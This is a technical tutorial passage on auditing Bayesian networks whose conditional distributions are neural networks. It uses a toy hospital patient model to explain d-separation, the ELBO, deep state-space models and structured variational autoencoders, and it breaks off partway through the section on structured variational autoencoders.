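# Auditing graphical models whose conditional distributions are neural networks

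## Background: graphical models, neural conditionals and a running example

A directed graphical model, or Bayesian network, describes how a set of random variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node in a graph, with arrows running into it from the variables that generate it, called its parents. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph. Each variable also has a rule that turns its parents' values into a probability distribution for that variable. People have used these models for decades in medical diagnosis, fault-finding and risk analysis, partly because an expert in the field can look at the graph and object to it.

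Since about 2013, researchers have been replacing the rules with neural networks. The results include structured variational autoencoders, deep state-space models for sequences, and deep probabilistic programs, which are written as ordinary code in languages such as Pyro. Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues argued in *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (2016) that graphical models give readable structure but make rigid assumptions, while neural networks are flexible but may have no interpretable structure. In one of their examples, video of a mouse, a graphical model described how the animal switched between short, repeated actions such as darts and grooming bouts, and a neural network mapped the animal's state to pixels.

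Auditing such a model means finding out which statements about it a user can rely on, and on what evidence. The graph is usually small enough to read, but the networks can have millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which is too many for a person to read.

### The graph, the factorization and d-separation

Write $x_1, \dots, x_M$ for the variables and $\mathrm{Pa}(x_j)$ for the parents of $x_j$. The model's joint distribution is a product with one conditional distribution per variable:

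$$p(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}p(x_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x_j)).$$

This product is the factorization. We can also use it to simulate data by first drawing the variables that have no parents, then drawing each remaining variable given the values of its parents.

Any joint distribution can be written as a product like this if each variable may depend on every earlier one. A graph with every possible arrow therefore rules out no distributions. A graph restricts the distribution only through its missing arrows, which impose conditional independence. Variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ when $p(A,B\mid C)=p(A\mid C)\,p(B\mid C)$, which means that once $C$ is known, learning $B$ does not change the distribution of $A$.

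Three small patterns are enough to read such independences off a graph of any size.

- Chain, $A \to B \to C$. In an example from Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*, nutrition affects height and height affects who plays basketball; among people of equal height, nutrition is no further guide to who plays.
- Fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$. Sunshine sells ice cream and causes sunburn, so the two rise and fall together over a summer, but among equally sunny days one is no guide to the other.
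- Collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$. Two coin tosses have nothing to do with each other, yet for someone who hears that exactly one came up heads, seeing one coin settles the other.

Chains and forks carry association until we condition on the middle variable, whereas a collider blocks association until we condition on the middle variable or anything downstream of it. Hartwig and colleagues suppose that sex and nutrition both affect height but are unrelated in the population. A study of only basketball players would find the two related, because players are tall, and a tall woman is more likely than a tall man to have eaten well as a child.

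The general rule is called d-separation. A path between two variables may follow arrows in either direction. A set of variables $S$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $S$, or a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between $A$ and $B$, it d-separates them, and $A$ and $B$ are then conditionally independent given $S$ in every distribution that has the graph's factorization. If $S$ does not d-separate them, at least one distribution with that factorization makes them dependent given $S$, so the graph alone cannot establish any more independences. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) set out this theorem in *d-Separation*, along with an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

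*Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) points out that particular parameter values can create extra independences that the graph does not show, so d-separation does not find them. The arrows also have no causal meaning by default. In Deleu's example, records of the weather and of a barometer's readings fit an arrow in either direction equally well. Moving the needle by hand rules out an arrow from the barometer to the weather, because the weather does not change. Finally, d-separation assumes that the graph is correct. Its results describe the model's distribution, and they apply to real people or machines only as far as the graph is right about them.

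### Neural conditionals

Traditionally each factor $p(x_j\mid\mathrm{Pa}(x_j))$ was a lookup table or a linear formula, and both quickly become inadequate. A table needs one entry for every combination of the variable's own value and its parents' values. If every variable has ten possible values, two parents mean 1,000 entries and five parents mean a million. A table also can't handle a continuous parent unless its values are first grouped into bins. The usual linear formula sets the variable's mean to a weighted sum of the parents and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, so the distribution always has a single peak and a spread that doesn't depend on the parents. No choice of coefficients can represent the outcome of a drug that works well in most patients and fails completely in some, because that outcome has two peaks.

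A neural conditional keeps the factor and changes how the model computes it. In the notation of Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*,

$$\eta=\mathrm{NeuralNet}(\mathrm{Pa}(x)),\qquad p(x\mid \mathrm{Pa}(x))=p(x\mid\eta),$$

where $\eta$ holds the parameters of some standard distribution, for instance a mean and a variance. The network itself is an ordinary deterministic function. The randomness comes from the draw that follows.

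The modeller still has to choose the standard distribution, and this choice limits the shapes the conditional distribution can take. If a network outputs the mean and variance of a single Gaussian, the mean can be a nonlinear function of the parents and the variance can change with them, but the distribution still has only one peak. A mixture density network outputs the parameters of several Gaussians, so its distribution can have several peaks.

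Using neural networks for the conditional distributions leaves the graph and the factorization unchanged. Briglia, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give a two-line proof that the conditional independences still hold, because they follow from the factorization alone. The model also stays modular because each network has its own weights, so an engineer can refit or replace one without changing the others.

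An auditor can't read a factor by inspection when it is a neural network. A table lists the probability of a bad outcome for a given kind of patient, and the sign and size of a coefficient in a linear formula give the direction and strength of an effect. A network's weights directly show neither the probabilities nor the effects, and the effect of one parent may reverse depending on the value of another. The output may not depend on some parent at all, because an arrow in the graph allows a dependence but doesn't guarantee one.

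### Latent variables, the posterior and the ELBO

Briglia and colleagues assume that the data record every variable in every sample. This makes training easy, because the log-probability of the data is a sum with one term per factor, and gradient descent can fit each network separately. The assumption fails for many of the models an auditor meets, because they contain latent variables, which are part of the model but never appear in the data.

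Write $x$ for everything observed and $z$ for everything latent. The model gives the joint probability $p_\theta(x,z)$ directly, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. Training needs the probability of the observed part alone, $p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x,z)\,dz$, and with neural networks inside the integral there is usually no feasible way to compute it. The same obstacle hides the posterior,

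$$p_\theta(z\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

the distribution of the latent variables given the data. For a doctor with a thermometer reading, the posterior is the answer to "how bad is the infection, probably?"

The variational autoencoder, introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), is the standard workaround. In its simplest form the graph has one arrow, $z\to x$. The latent $z$ has a fixed prior, typically a standard Gaussian, and a network maps $z$ to the distribution of $x$. A second network, called the inference network or encoder, takes $x$ and outputs an approximate posterior $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, for instance as a mean and variance for $z$. It has its own weights $\phi$ and its own pattern of dependences, which needs a separate check. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each data point, whereas the variational autoencoder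 uses the same encoder for all of them.

Training both networks together takes a single objective. For any choice of $q_\phi$,

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The expectation on the right therefore cannot exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its distance below $\log p_\theta(x)$ is exactly the error of the inference network, measured as a divergence from the true posterior. Writing $p_\theta(x,z)$ as $p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z)$ gives the more familiar form:

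$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)\big).$$

The expectation is a reconstruction term. It is high when latent values drawn from the inference network make the actual data probable. The divergence is a charge for moving away from the prior, and the more specific the inference network gets about a particular data point, the higher the charge. (This divergence compares $q_\phi$ with the prior. The one in the previous formula compares $q_\phi$ with the posterior, and it is easy to mix them up.)

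Both terms of the ELBO can be computed exactly in a small example. Let $z$ be the severity of an infection, with a standard Gaussian prior, and let $x$ be degrees of fever, Gaussian around $z$ with variance 1. For a patient with 2 degrees of fever, the exact posterior for $z$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the log-probability of the reading is −2.27. If the inference network outputs that posterior, the reconstruction term is −1.67 and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.60, so the ELBO equals the log-probability, −2.27. If the network outputs the prior regardless of the reading, the KL divergence is zero but the reconstruction term is −3.42, so the ELBO is 1.15 below the log-probability.

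The gradient has to pass through the random draw of $z$. For Gaussian latents, this is usually done by writing $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, with the noise $\varepsilon$ drawn separately, which makes $z$ a smooth function of the inference network's outputs. Gradient ascent can then adjust $\theta$ and $\phi$ together. A rising ELBO can come from a better model, a more accurate inference network, or both, and we can't tell which from the ELBO alone.

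### A daily patient model

The running example is a hospital trial that follows each patient for $N$ days. Each day the patient receives a randomly drawn antibiotic dose, and staff record the dose, the patient's temperature, and the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a high level is a sign of kidney trouble. The severity of the infection and the state of the kidneys drive the course of the illness, but nobody measures either directly.

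| Variable on day $t$ | In the data? | Parents | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose $D_t$ | yes | none | known from the trial protocol |
| Infection $I_t$ | no, latent | $I_{t-1}$, $D_{t-1}$ | neural network |
| Kidney function $K_t$ | no, latent | $K_{t-1}$, $I_{t-1}$ | neural network |
| Temperature $T_t$ | yes | $I_t$ | neural network |
| Creatinine $C_t$ | yes | $K_t$ | neural network |

On the first day infection and kidney function have no parents, and each has a simple prior. The factorization is

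$$p(D,I,K,T,C)=p(I_1)\,p(K_1)\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(D_t)\,p(T_t\mid I_t)\,p(C_t\mid K_t)\prod_{t=1}^{N-1}p(I_{t+1}\mid I_t,D_t)\,p(K_{t+1}\mid K_t,I_t).$$

The factors for $I_{t+1}$ and $K_{t+1}$ are the transitions, which carry the latent state from one day to the next. The factors for $T_t$ and $C_t$ are the emissions, which produce the day's measurements from that day's state. Each factor is a neural conditional. For example, infection $I_{t+1}$ could follow a Gaussian whose mean and variance a network computes from $I_t$ and $D_t$, with the same network used for every day. The graph contains all three patterns of d-separation: the chain $D_1\to I_2\to K_3$, the fork $T_2\leftarrow I_2\to K_3$, and the collider $I_1\to I_2\leftarrow D_1$.

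A clinician would first question the missing arrows. The graph has no arrow from dose to kidney function, although some real antibiotics, such as gentamicin, can damage the kidneys directly. It also has no arrow from kidney function to infection, although weak kidneys clear many drugs more slowly and so change the effect of a given dose. Both omissions may be errors, but people can see them in the graph.

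Models with the same structure as this toy example have been used on real patient records. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, modelled the records of 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients with a latent state that changes over time, treatments that act on the state, and diagnoses and lab results that depend on it. They replaced the linear maps in a classical linear model with neural networks and kept its conditional independences. More recent work calls such models medical world models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, review the field and write its central problem as $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, the distribution of the next patient state given the present state and a clinical action. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a transition of the same form in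 a learned latent space.

The toy differs from these systems in two ways that matter for an audit. When Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag again modelled diabetic patients in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (2017), the latent state was a single block of 50 unnamed numbers. The toy has two latent variables with clinical names, which make it much easier to read but raise the question of whether the names are accurate. Doctors chose the drugs in the diabetes records and could take the patient's whole history into account, whereas the toy's dose is drawn at random, so nothing about the patient influences it.

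### The auditor's question

Geiger and colleagues asked whether one can tell, without numerical calculation, if the probability of one variable given others in an ordinary Bayesian network depends on the parameters stored at a particular node. Those parameters were typically the entries of a table. The same question applies to the patient model, where the parameters are the weights of a neural network and an answer from the graph alone is much more useful.

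Suppose the developers of the patient model hand it over fully trained, along with a list of claims. They claim that the dose affects creatinine only through the infection, and that a higher dose reduces the infection. They also claim that today's infection and kidney function contain everything in the patient's past that matters for tomorrow, and that the variable called "infection" measures infection rather than something else that raises temperature. Finally, they claim that the inference network's estimate for a new patient is close to the model's own posterior. The auditor has to determine which of these claims hold whatever the weights are, and which depend on the particular weights learned in training.

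## Building a deep state-space model

The developers of the patient model had to choose the arrows and a family of distributions for each variable, write the networks, and train them. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag's deep Markov model shows each step in its simplest form, and most later designs differ from it by a few arrows. Layers such as Mamba are also called state-space models, but they have no random latent variables for a graph to connect. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes them as linear-time recurrent compression, a way to summarise a sequence inside a neural network.

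### Choosing the arrows

Write $z_t$ for the latent state on day $t$, $x_t$ for the measurements and $u_t$ for the treatment. In the patient model these are the pair $(I_t,K_t)$, the pair $(T_t,C_t)$ and the dose $D_t$. Girin, Leglaive and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders*, start their review of such models from a factorization that rules out almost nothing. With treatments that act from the next day on, it is

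$$p(x_{1:N},z_{1:N}\mid u_{1:N})=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(z_t\mid z_{1:t-1},x_{1:t-1},u_{1:t-1})\;p(x_t\mid z_{1:t},x_{1:t-1},u_{1:t-1}).$$

Here every earlier state and measurement is a parent of every later one. A state-space model deletes most of these arrows and keeps only

$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},u_{t-1})\quad\text{and}\quad p(x_t\mid z_t).$$

In the patient model, the first of these means that today's state depends on the past only through yesterday's infection, kidney function and dose. The second means that today's measurements depend only on today's state, so yesterday's fever has no direct effect on today's. Together they imply that $z_t$ d-separates all earlier days from all later ones, which is the Markov property.

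The graph of a deep Markov model has a single arrow from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$, even when the state has 100 components. That arrow allows each component to affect every other, so the graph doesn't restrict how the components interact. The patient model encodes stronger assumptions because it splits the state into two named variables and leaves out some of the arrows between them.

### Choosing the distributions

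The deep Markov model uses a Gaussian for the latent state and whatever family suits the data for the measurements, for instance a Gaussian for a temperature or a Bernoulli distribution (a weighted coin toss) for a yes-or-no diagnosis:

$$z_1\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t),\qquad x_t\sim\Pi\big(F_\kappa(z_t)\big).$$

The transition has mean $\mu_t=G_\alpha(z_{t-1},u_{t-1})$ and covariance $\Sigma_t=S_\beta(z_{t-1},u_{t-1})$. $F_\kappa$ computes the parameters of the emission $\Pi$. All three functions are neural networks, and their weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ make up $\theta$.

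Krishnan and colleagues published this model in 2015 as the deep Kalman filter. If $G_\alpha$ and $F_\kappa$ are matrix multiplications and the covariance does not depend on the state, it becomes the classical Kalman filter, long used in satellite navigation and weather systems. The posterior can be computed exactly in the linear case, and some structured variational autoencoders keep this advantage by making only the emission neural. The 2015 version also gave the transition network the time elapsed since the previous step, which helps when patients come in at irregular intervals.

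The choice of family can remove arrows too. Krishnan and colleagues make $S_\beta$ diagonal, so the components of today's state are independent given yesterday's state and treatment. This agrees with the patient model's graph, which has no arrow between $I_t$ and $K_t$. A full covariance matrix would let infection and kidney function rise and fall together for reasons the graph does not show, and someone who checked only the arrows between days would miss this dependence.

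### Writing the networks

For the transition mean, Krishnan and colleagues mix a linear formula with a network:

$$G_\alpha(z_{t-1})=(1-g)\odot(Wz_{t-1}+b)+g\odot m.$$

The vectors $g$ and $m$ are the outputs of two small networks that take $z_{t-1}$ as input, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Each component of the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. The matching component of the state follows the linear formula when the gate is near 0 and follows $m$ when it is near 1. Training starts with $W$ as the identity matrix and $b$ at zero, so the linear part initially predicts that the state will not change. Another layer on top of $m$ computes the variances. If the gate for some component stays near 0 over the whole range of states in the data, an auditor can read the matching row of $W$ as ordinary coefficients.

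The patient model needs more care, because the inputs to each network have to match the arrows. A programmer might write one network that takes $I_t$, $K_t$ and $D_t$ and returns the distributions of both $I_{t+1}$ and $K_{t+1}$. This adds an arrow from the dose to kidney function and another from kidney function to infection, both of which a clinician would have asked about. Avoiding them takes two networks, one for $I_{t+1}$ that takes only $I_t$ and $D_t$, and one for $K_{t+1}$ that takes only $K_t$ and $I_t$.

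We can count what the networks cost in readability. For a two-dimensional state, a linear Gaussian transition with diagonal noise has 8 numbers: four in the matrix, two offsets and two variances. Replace it with a network that has two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs (two means and two variances), and the count becomes

$$(2\cdot 64+64)+(64\cdot 64+64)+(64\cdot 4+4)=192+4160+260=4612.$$

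The patient model's two separate networks, at the same hidden size, have 4,482 weights each. A linear formula in place of each network would need four numbers: two coefficients, an offset and a variance. A clinician could check these against experience. For example, the coefficient of dose in the infection formula should be negative.

Real models are larger. By the formulas above, the transition that Krishnan and colleagues trained on music, with 100 latent components and 200 hidden units, has about 100,000 weights. A linear transition of that size has 10,200 numbers, which is also too many to read one by one, but its matrix allows shortcuts that have no counterpart in the neural version. The matrix's powers give the average effect of today's state any number of steps ahead, and its eigenvalues show whether a disturbance dies out or grows.

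The networks do improve the fit. When Krishnan and colleagues compared linear and neural versions of the model on records of diabetes patients, the version with neural networks in both the transition and the emission scored best on held-out patients.

### Training

For a sequence, the ELBO splits into one group of terms per day. Leaving out the treatments for brevity, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid z_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_1\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_1)\big)-\sum_{t=2}^{N}\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

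The reconstruction term splits by day because each day's measurements depend only on that day's state. The divergence also splits by day because the model and the inference network both generate the states one day at a time. Each daily divergence compares two Gaussians, so it has an exact formula. Krishnan and colleagues used this form because estimating the whole divergence from samples gives very noisy gradients.

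The daily divergences train the transition network. Suppose it predicts today's infection as 0.8 with variance 0.25, and the inference network, which takes the temperatures as input, estimates 1.0 with variance 0.2. The divergence for that day is 0.09. If the transition network had predicted −1.0 with the same variance, the divergence would be 8.01, and the gradient would push the prediction and the inference network's estimate towards each other.

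The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Pick a small batch of patient sequences.
2. Run the inference network on each sequence to get a mean and variance for each day's state. In the deep Markov model this is a recurrent network that reads the measurements backwards from the last day, combined with the state drawn for the previous day.
3. Draw one latent sequence for each patient from these distributions.
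4. Compute the log-probability of the measurements given the drawn states, and the divergence for each day.
5. Add them up and compute the gradient with respect to both $\theta$ and $\phi$.
6. Move both sets of weights a small step uphill.

On the music data, Krishnan and colleagues got better results by raising the weight on the divergences from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 updates.

The graph also makes missing measurements easy to handle. Lab values were often absent from the diabetes records. Since no variable in this graph depends on a measurement, and measurements on the same day are independent given the state, the correct way to handle a missing value is to drop its term from the sum.

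A weakness of this objective is that it scores the transition only one step ahead. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) point out that perfect one-step predictions would also give perfect long-range ones, but when a network has limited capacity, the version that predicts best one step ahead may not predict best ten steps ahead. They proposed adding a term, latent overshooting, that compares predictions made several steps ahead with the inference network's later estimates. This term helped several of the models they tried, although their final agent did not need it.

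### Adding arrows

Most variants of the deep Markov model restore some of the arrows that the state-space assumption deleted. One small change is to add an arrow $x_t\to z_{t+1}$ from each observation to the next state. In the patient model, temperature could affect the next day's infection, which is plausible because fever can slow the growth of some bacteria. The model no longer assumes that today's measurement and tomorrow's state are independent given today's state. The Markov property still holds, because $z_t$ blocks every path from earlier days to later ones.

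If each observation also directly affects the next, through an arrow $x_t\to x_{t+1}$, the state alone no longer separates past from future. Yesterday's temperature can now affect tomorrow's through today's, by a path that bypasses the infection. The current state and current observation together still separate past from future.

Krishnan and colleagues tested both arrows at once on four collections of piano music, where each observation records which of 88 notes are sounding. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per time step on held-out pieces, estimated by sampling, and lower values are better.

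| Model | Bach chorales | Nottingham | Piano | MuseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no latent variables | 8.71 | 4.46 | 8.37 | 8.13 |
| Deep Markov model | 6.39 | 2.77 | 7.84 | 6.83 |
| With arrows from the previous notes | 6.29 | 2.68 | 7.59 | 6.36 |
| With arrows among simultaneous notes as well | 5.12 | 2.31 | 7.05 | 6.05 |

The arrows from the previous notes improved the score on all four collections, by between 0.09 and 0.48. The emission had treated the 88 notes as independent given the state. The last row replaces it with one in which each note's probability also depends on other notes in the same time step. This helped more than the arrows had on three of the four collections, and more than ten times as much on the chorales. So the independence assumption that fitted the chorales worst was the one between notes in the same chord, which a diagram with one node per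 time step does not show.

These scores are only indirect evidence about the arrows. A better likelihood may mean that leaving out an arrow was wrong, or that the larger model was easier to train. An earlier model with the same independences as the deep Markov model, but with binary latent variables and a simpler inference network, did much worse on all four collections. On the chorales, its upper bound on the negative log-likelihood was 8.05, compared with 6.93 for the deep Markov model. The difference in score between two models with the same graph can therefore be larger than the improvement from adding the arrows through time.

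The variational recurrent network goes much further. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, gave the model a memory $h_t$, a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step:

$$z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_{t-1}),\qquad x_t\sim p(x_t\mid z_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad h_t=f(x_t,z_t,h_{t-1}).$$

Since $h_{t-1}$ is a function of all earlier observations and latent variables, they all become parents of $z_t$ and $x_t$. This restores every arrow between states and observations in the general factorization, so the graph over $z$ and $x$ implies no conditional independence. The past and future are still independent given the memory, but this is a weak guarantee when the memory is large enough to store most of the past. Chung and colleagues used memories of 1,200 to 4,000 units.

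Girin and colleagues distinguish a compact graph, which contains only the random variables, from a developed graph, which also shows deterministic quantities such as $h_t$. The developed graph of a variational recurrent network can mislead because it has only a few arrows per time step and looks about as sparse as the graph of a state-space model. To find which independences hold among the random variables, an auditor has to remove $h_t$ and connect all the variables it linked.

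The additional arrows helped on speech. On half-second clips of one speaker's voice, a recurrent network without latent variables reached an average log-likelihood of 7,413. The variational recurrent network reached at least 9,223, and a version whose latent variables did not depend on the past reached at least 8,933. However, the additional arrows make the model's structure harder to read. Krishnan and colleagues also note that missing data become much harder to handle in recurrent models of this kind, because each observation affects the memory and a missing one therefore affects every later step.

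The recurrent state-space model lies between these designs. Hafner and colleagues built it for PlaNet, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from camera images, and the later Dreamer agents use it too. In the notation used here,

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},u_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t),\qquad x_t\sim p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

The observations do not enter the memory $h_t$ when the model generates data, so they remain independent of one another given the full sequence of latent states and actions. But the stochastic state $z_t$ is no longer Markov. The path $z_{t-1}\to h_t\to h_{t+1}\to z_{t+1}$ bypasses $z_t$, so separating past from future requires the pair $(h_t,z_t)$. In PlaNet, the stochastic state has 30 numbers and the memory has 200, so someone who examined only the stochastic state would miss most of what the model carries forward.

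Hafner and colleagues added the memory because random transitions lose information. A purely stochastic model could in principle remember something by setting a component's variance to zero, but training may not find that solution. They compared the full model with purely stochastic and purely deterministic versions on six control tasks. Both parts mattered on every task, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. According to *World Models* (2026), DreamerV2 later replaced the Gaussian latent state with discrete categories. This changes the family of distributions but not the arrows in the graph. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same equations as a common design, and summarises them as $h_t$ carrying memory and $z_t$ capturing uncertainty. That summary is slightly too simple, because $h_t$ is uncertain too. Its update rule is deterministic, but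 it is computed from random draws of earlier states.

Adding such a memory to the patient model would invalidate two of the developers' claims. Today's infection and kidney function would no longer capture everything in the past that affects tomorrow, because the memory could carry information about a dose from the first day to the tenth. The dose could also affect creatinine without acting through the infection, since the memory takes in every dose and feeds directly into the emission. The memory could therefore carry a direct toxic effect of the drug on the kidneys, even though the developed graph has no arrow from dose to kidney function.

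A developer can check whether the data require a model with memory. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) proposes testing whether older history helps predict the errors left over from predictions based on the current state. If it does, either the state is missing information or the transition network is using the state poorly.

### Changing the transition and keeping the arrows

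Some newer designs keep almost the same graph but change its conditional distributions. A Gaussian transition has only one peak, so *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (Ruder and Wojnowicz, 2026) replaces it with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a draw of $z_t$ through a series of small denoising steps. Each step is computed by a network that also receives the earlier states. The diffusion model, the inference network and the emission are trained together on a single ELBO.

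The test compared a deep Kalman filter with the diffusion version on a simulated series in which the state shrinks by a tenth at each step and then jumps up or down by 4 with equal probability. From a state of 0, the next state is always 4 or −4, but the best-fitting single Gaussian has its peak at 0. As expected, the deep Kalman filter put probability between the two peaks, while the diffusion version recovered both peaks. The deep Kalman filter also reconstructed the observed series poorly. The test used only one series, with one latent dimension and two peaks by design, so it shows that the Gaussian can fail badly but not how often it does in practice.

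Ruder and Wojnowicz let the transition and the emission depend on the last $j$ states. When $j=1$, the graph has the same arrows as the deep Markov model, and when $j$ is larger, the last $j$ states together separate past from future. The graph's guarantees are as easy to read as before, but the diffusion transition is harder to inspect than a Gaussian one. For any chosen state, an auditor can read a Gaussian's mean and variance directly from the network's output, but has to draw many samples from a diffusion model to see its distribution.

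Another approach is to build known physics into the networks. *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026) compares three models of a simulated building frame shaken by earthquakes and measured by only a few acceleration sensors. The first is an ordinary deep Markov model. The second, a neural extended Kalman filter, arranges the latent state into displacements and velocities and replaces the inference network with the update equations of a classical filter. The third puts a simplified physical model of the frame inside the transition and emission, and uses networks to learn what the physics does not explain. The patient model could similarly combine a textbook equation for how the kidneys clear creatinine with a network for the remainder.

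All three have the same basic graph, in which a latent state evolves and produces the measurements. Physical structure made the latent states easier to interpret but did not guarantee accurate predictions. The tutorial distinguishes reconstruction from forecasting, two tests that papers often confuse. In reconstruction, the model is given the whole recording and reproduces it. In forecasting, it is given only a short opening stretch and has to predict the rest from the known inputs alone. Forecasting errors were about three to five times as large as reconstruction errors. During reconstruction, each new measurement corrects the latent state, which can hide the errors of a poor transition network. A model of a patient that closely reproduces last week's temperatures may therefore still predict next week's poorly.

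## Building a structured variational autoencoder

Johnson and colleagues introduced the structured variational autoencoder, or SVAE, in 2016. They built the distribution of the latent variables from tables, matrices and Gaussians, and put neural networks only between the latent variables and the data. They did this partly to keep the latent part of the model readable. Someone who studies mice, for example, wants to know which actions follow which, and rarely cares how a posture turns into pixels. They also wanted to use the fast algorithms that classical latent models have for computing the posterior, which stop working once a neural network defines the transitions between latent states.

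For the patient model, the design replaces the two transition networks with linear formulas and leaves the emission networks alone:

$$I_{t+1}=a\,I_t+b\,D_t+\text{noise},\qquad K_{t+1}=c\,K_t+d\,I_t+\text{noise}.$$

This cuts the transition from almost 9,000 weights to eight numbers, counting the offsets and noise variances. In matrix form the state is multiplied each day by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\ d&c\end{pmatrix},$$

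and the zero is the missing arrow from kidney function to infection. The developers have to fix that entry at zero themselves, since training would otherwise fill it in.

### Three latent models and what can be read in them

The simplest of Johnson and colleagues' three models is a mixture. It draws a cluster $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then a latent point $z$ from that cluster's Gaussian, and a network turns $z$ into the distribution of the data:

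$$k\sim\pi,\qquad z\mid k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad x\mid z\sim\mathcal N\big(f_\gamma(z),S_\gamma(z)\big).$$

The weights $\pi_k$ give the share of the data in each cluster, and $\Sigma_k$ gives its spread in the latent space. The centre $\mu_k$ means little to a clinician, but the emission network can convert it into a typical temperature chart. Johnson and colleagues tried the model on points arranged in spiral arms. An ordinary Gaussian mixture did not fit the arms because its clusters have to be ellipses. A network without clusters fitted the overall shape but did not assign points to arms, whereas the combined model did both.

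For sequences, they used a linear dynamical system, $z_t=Az_{t-1}+B\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The eigenvalues of $A$ give the timescales of the system. An eigenvalue of 0.8 per day means that a disturbance halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8\approx 3.1$ days, and a pair of complex eigenvalues produces an oscillation. In the patient model, the eigenvalues are $a$ and $c$, the persistence of the infection and of the kidney state. Eigenvalues are also safer to interpret than the individual entries of $A$, because rotating or stretching the latent axes gives an equivalent model with different entries but the same eigenvalues.

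The third model, a switching linear dynamical system, has several such matrices and a discrete state $k_t$ that selects one at each step:

$$k_t\mid k_{t-1}\sim\pi_{k_{t-1}},\qquad z_t=A_{k_t}z_{t-1}+B_{k_t}\varepsilon_t.$$

Each row of the switching matrix $\pi$ lists the probabilities of the next state given the current one. The diagonal entries determine how long each state lasts on average. A state that continues with probability 0.95 lasts $1/(1-0.95)=20$ steps on average, or two thirds of a second in video at 30 frames per second. The patient model could have one state for an infection that responds to the antibiotic and another for one that resists it, each with its own dose coefficient $b$.

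With the discrete state added, $z_t$ alone no longer separates past from future, because the path through $k_t$ bypasses it. Only the pair $(k_t,z_t)$ does. The graph also has no arrow from $z_{t-1}$ to $k_t$, so in this model a severe infection is no more likely than a mild one to become resistant. The recurrent version of the model adds this arrow. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey of models of brain recordings, describes the recurrent version as approximating a nonlinear system by switching between linear modes.

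### Combining the data with the prior

The emission network is still an obstacle, since it makes the exact posterior non-Gaussian even when the prior is Gaussian. In an SVAE the encoder therefore does not output the posterior. For each time step it outputs a potential, a function $\psi_\phi(z_t;x_t)$ that scores how well each latent value fits that step's data. The potential is conjugate to the prior, which means that multiplying the two gives a distribution of the same family as the prior. For a Gaussian prior, the potential is a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from the encoder. The approximate posterior is the product

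$$q(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p_\theta(z)\prod_{t=1}^{N}\psi_\phi(z_t;x_t).$$

Suppose the prior for today's infection has mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder turns a high temperature into a potential with mean 2 and variance 0.5. Precisions, the inverses of the variances, add up, and the new mean is the average of the two means weighted by precision:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+2}=0.33,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1\cdot 0+2\cdot 2}{1+2}=1.33.$$

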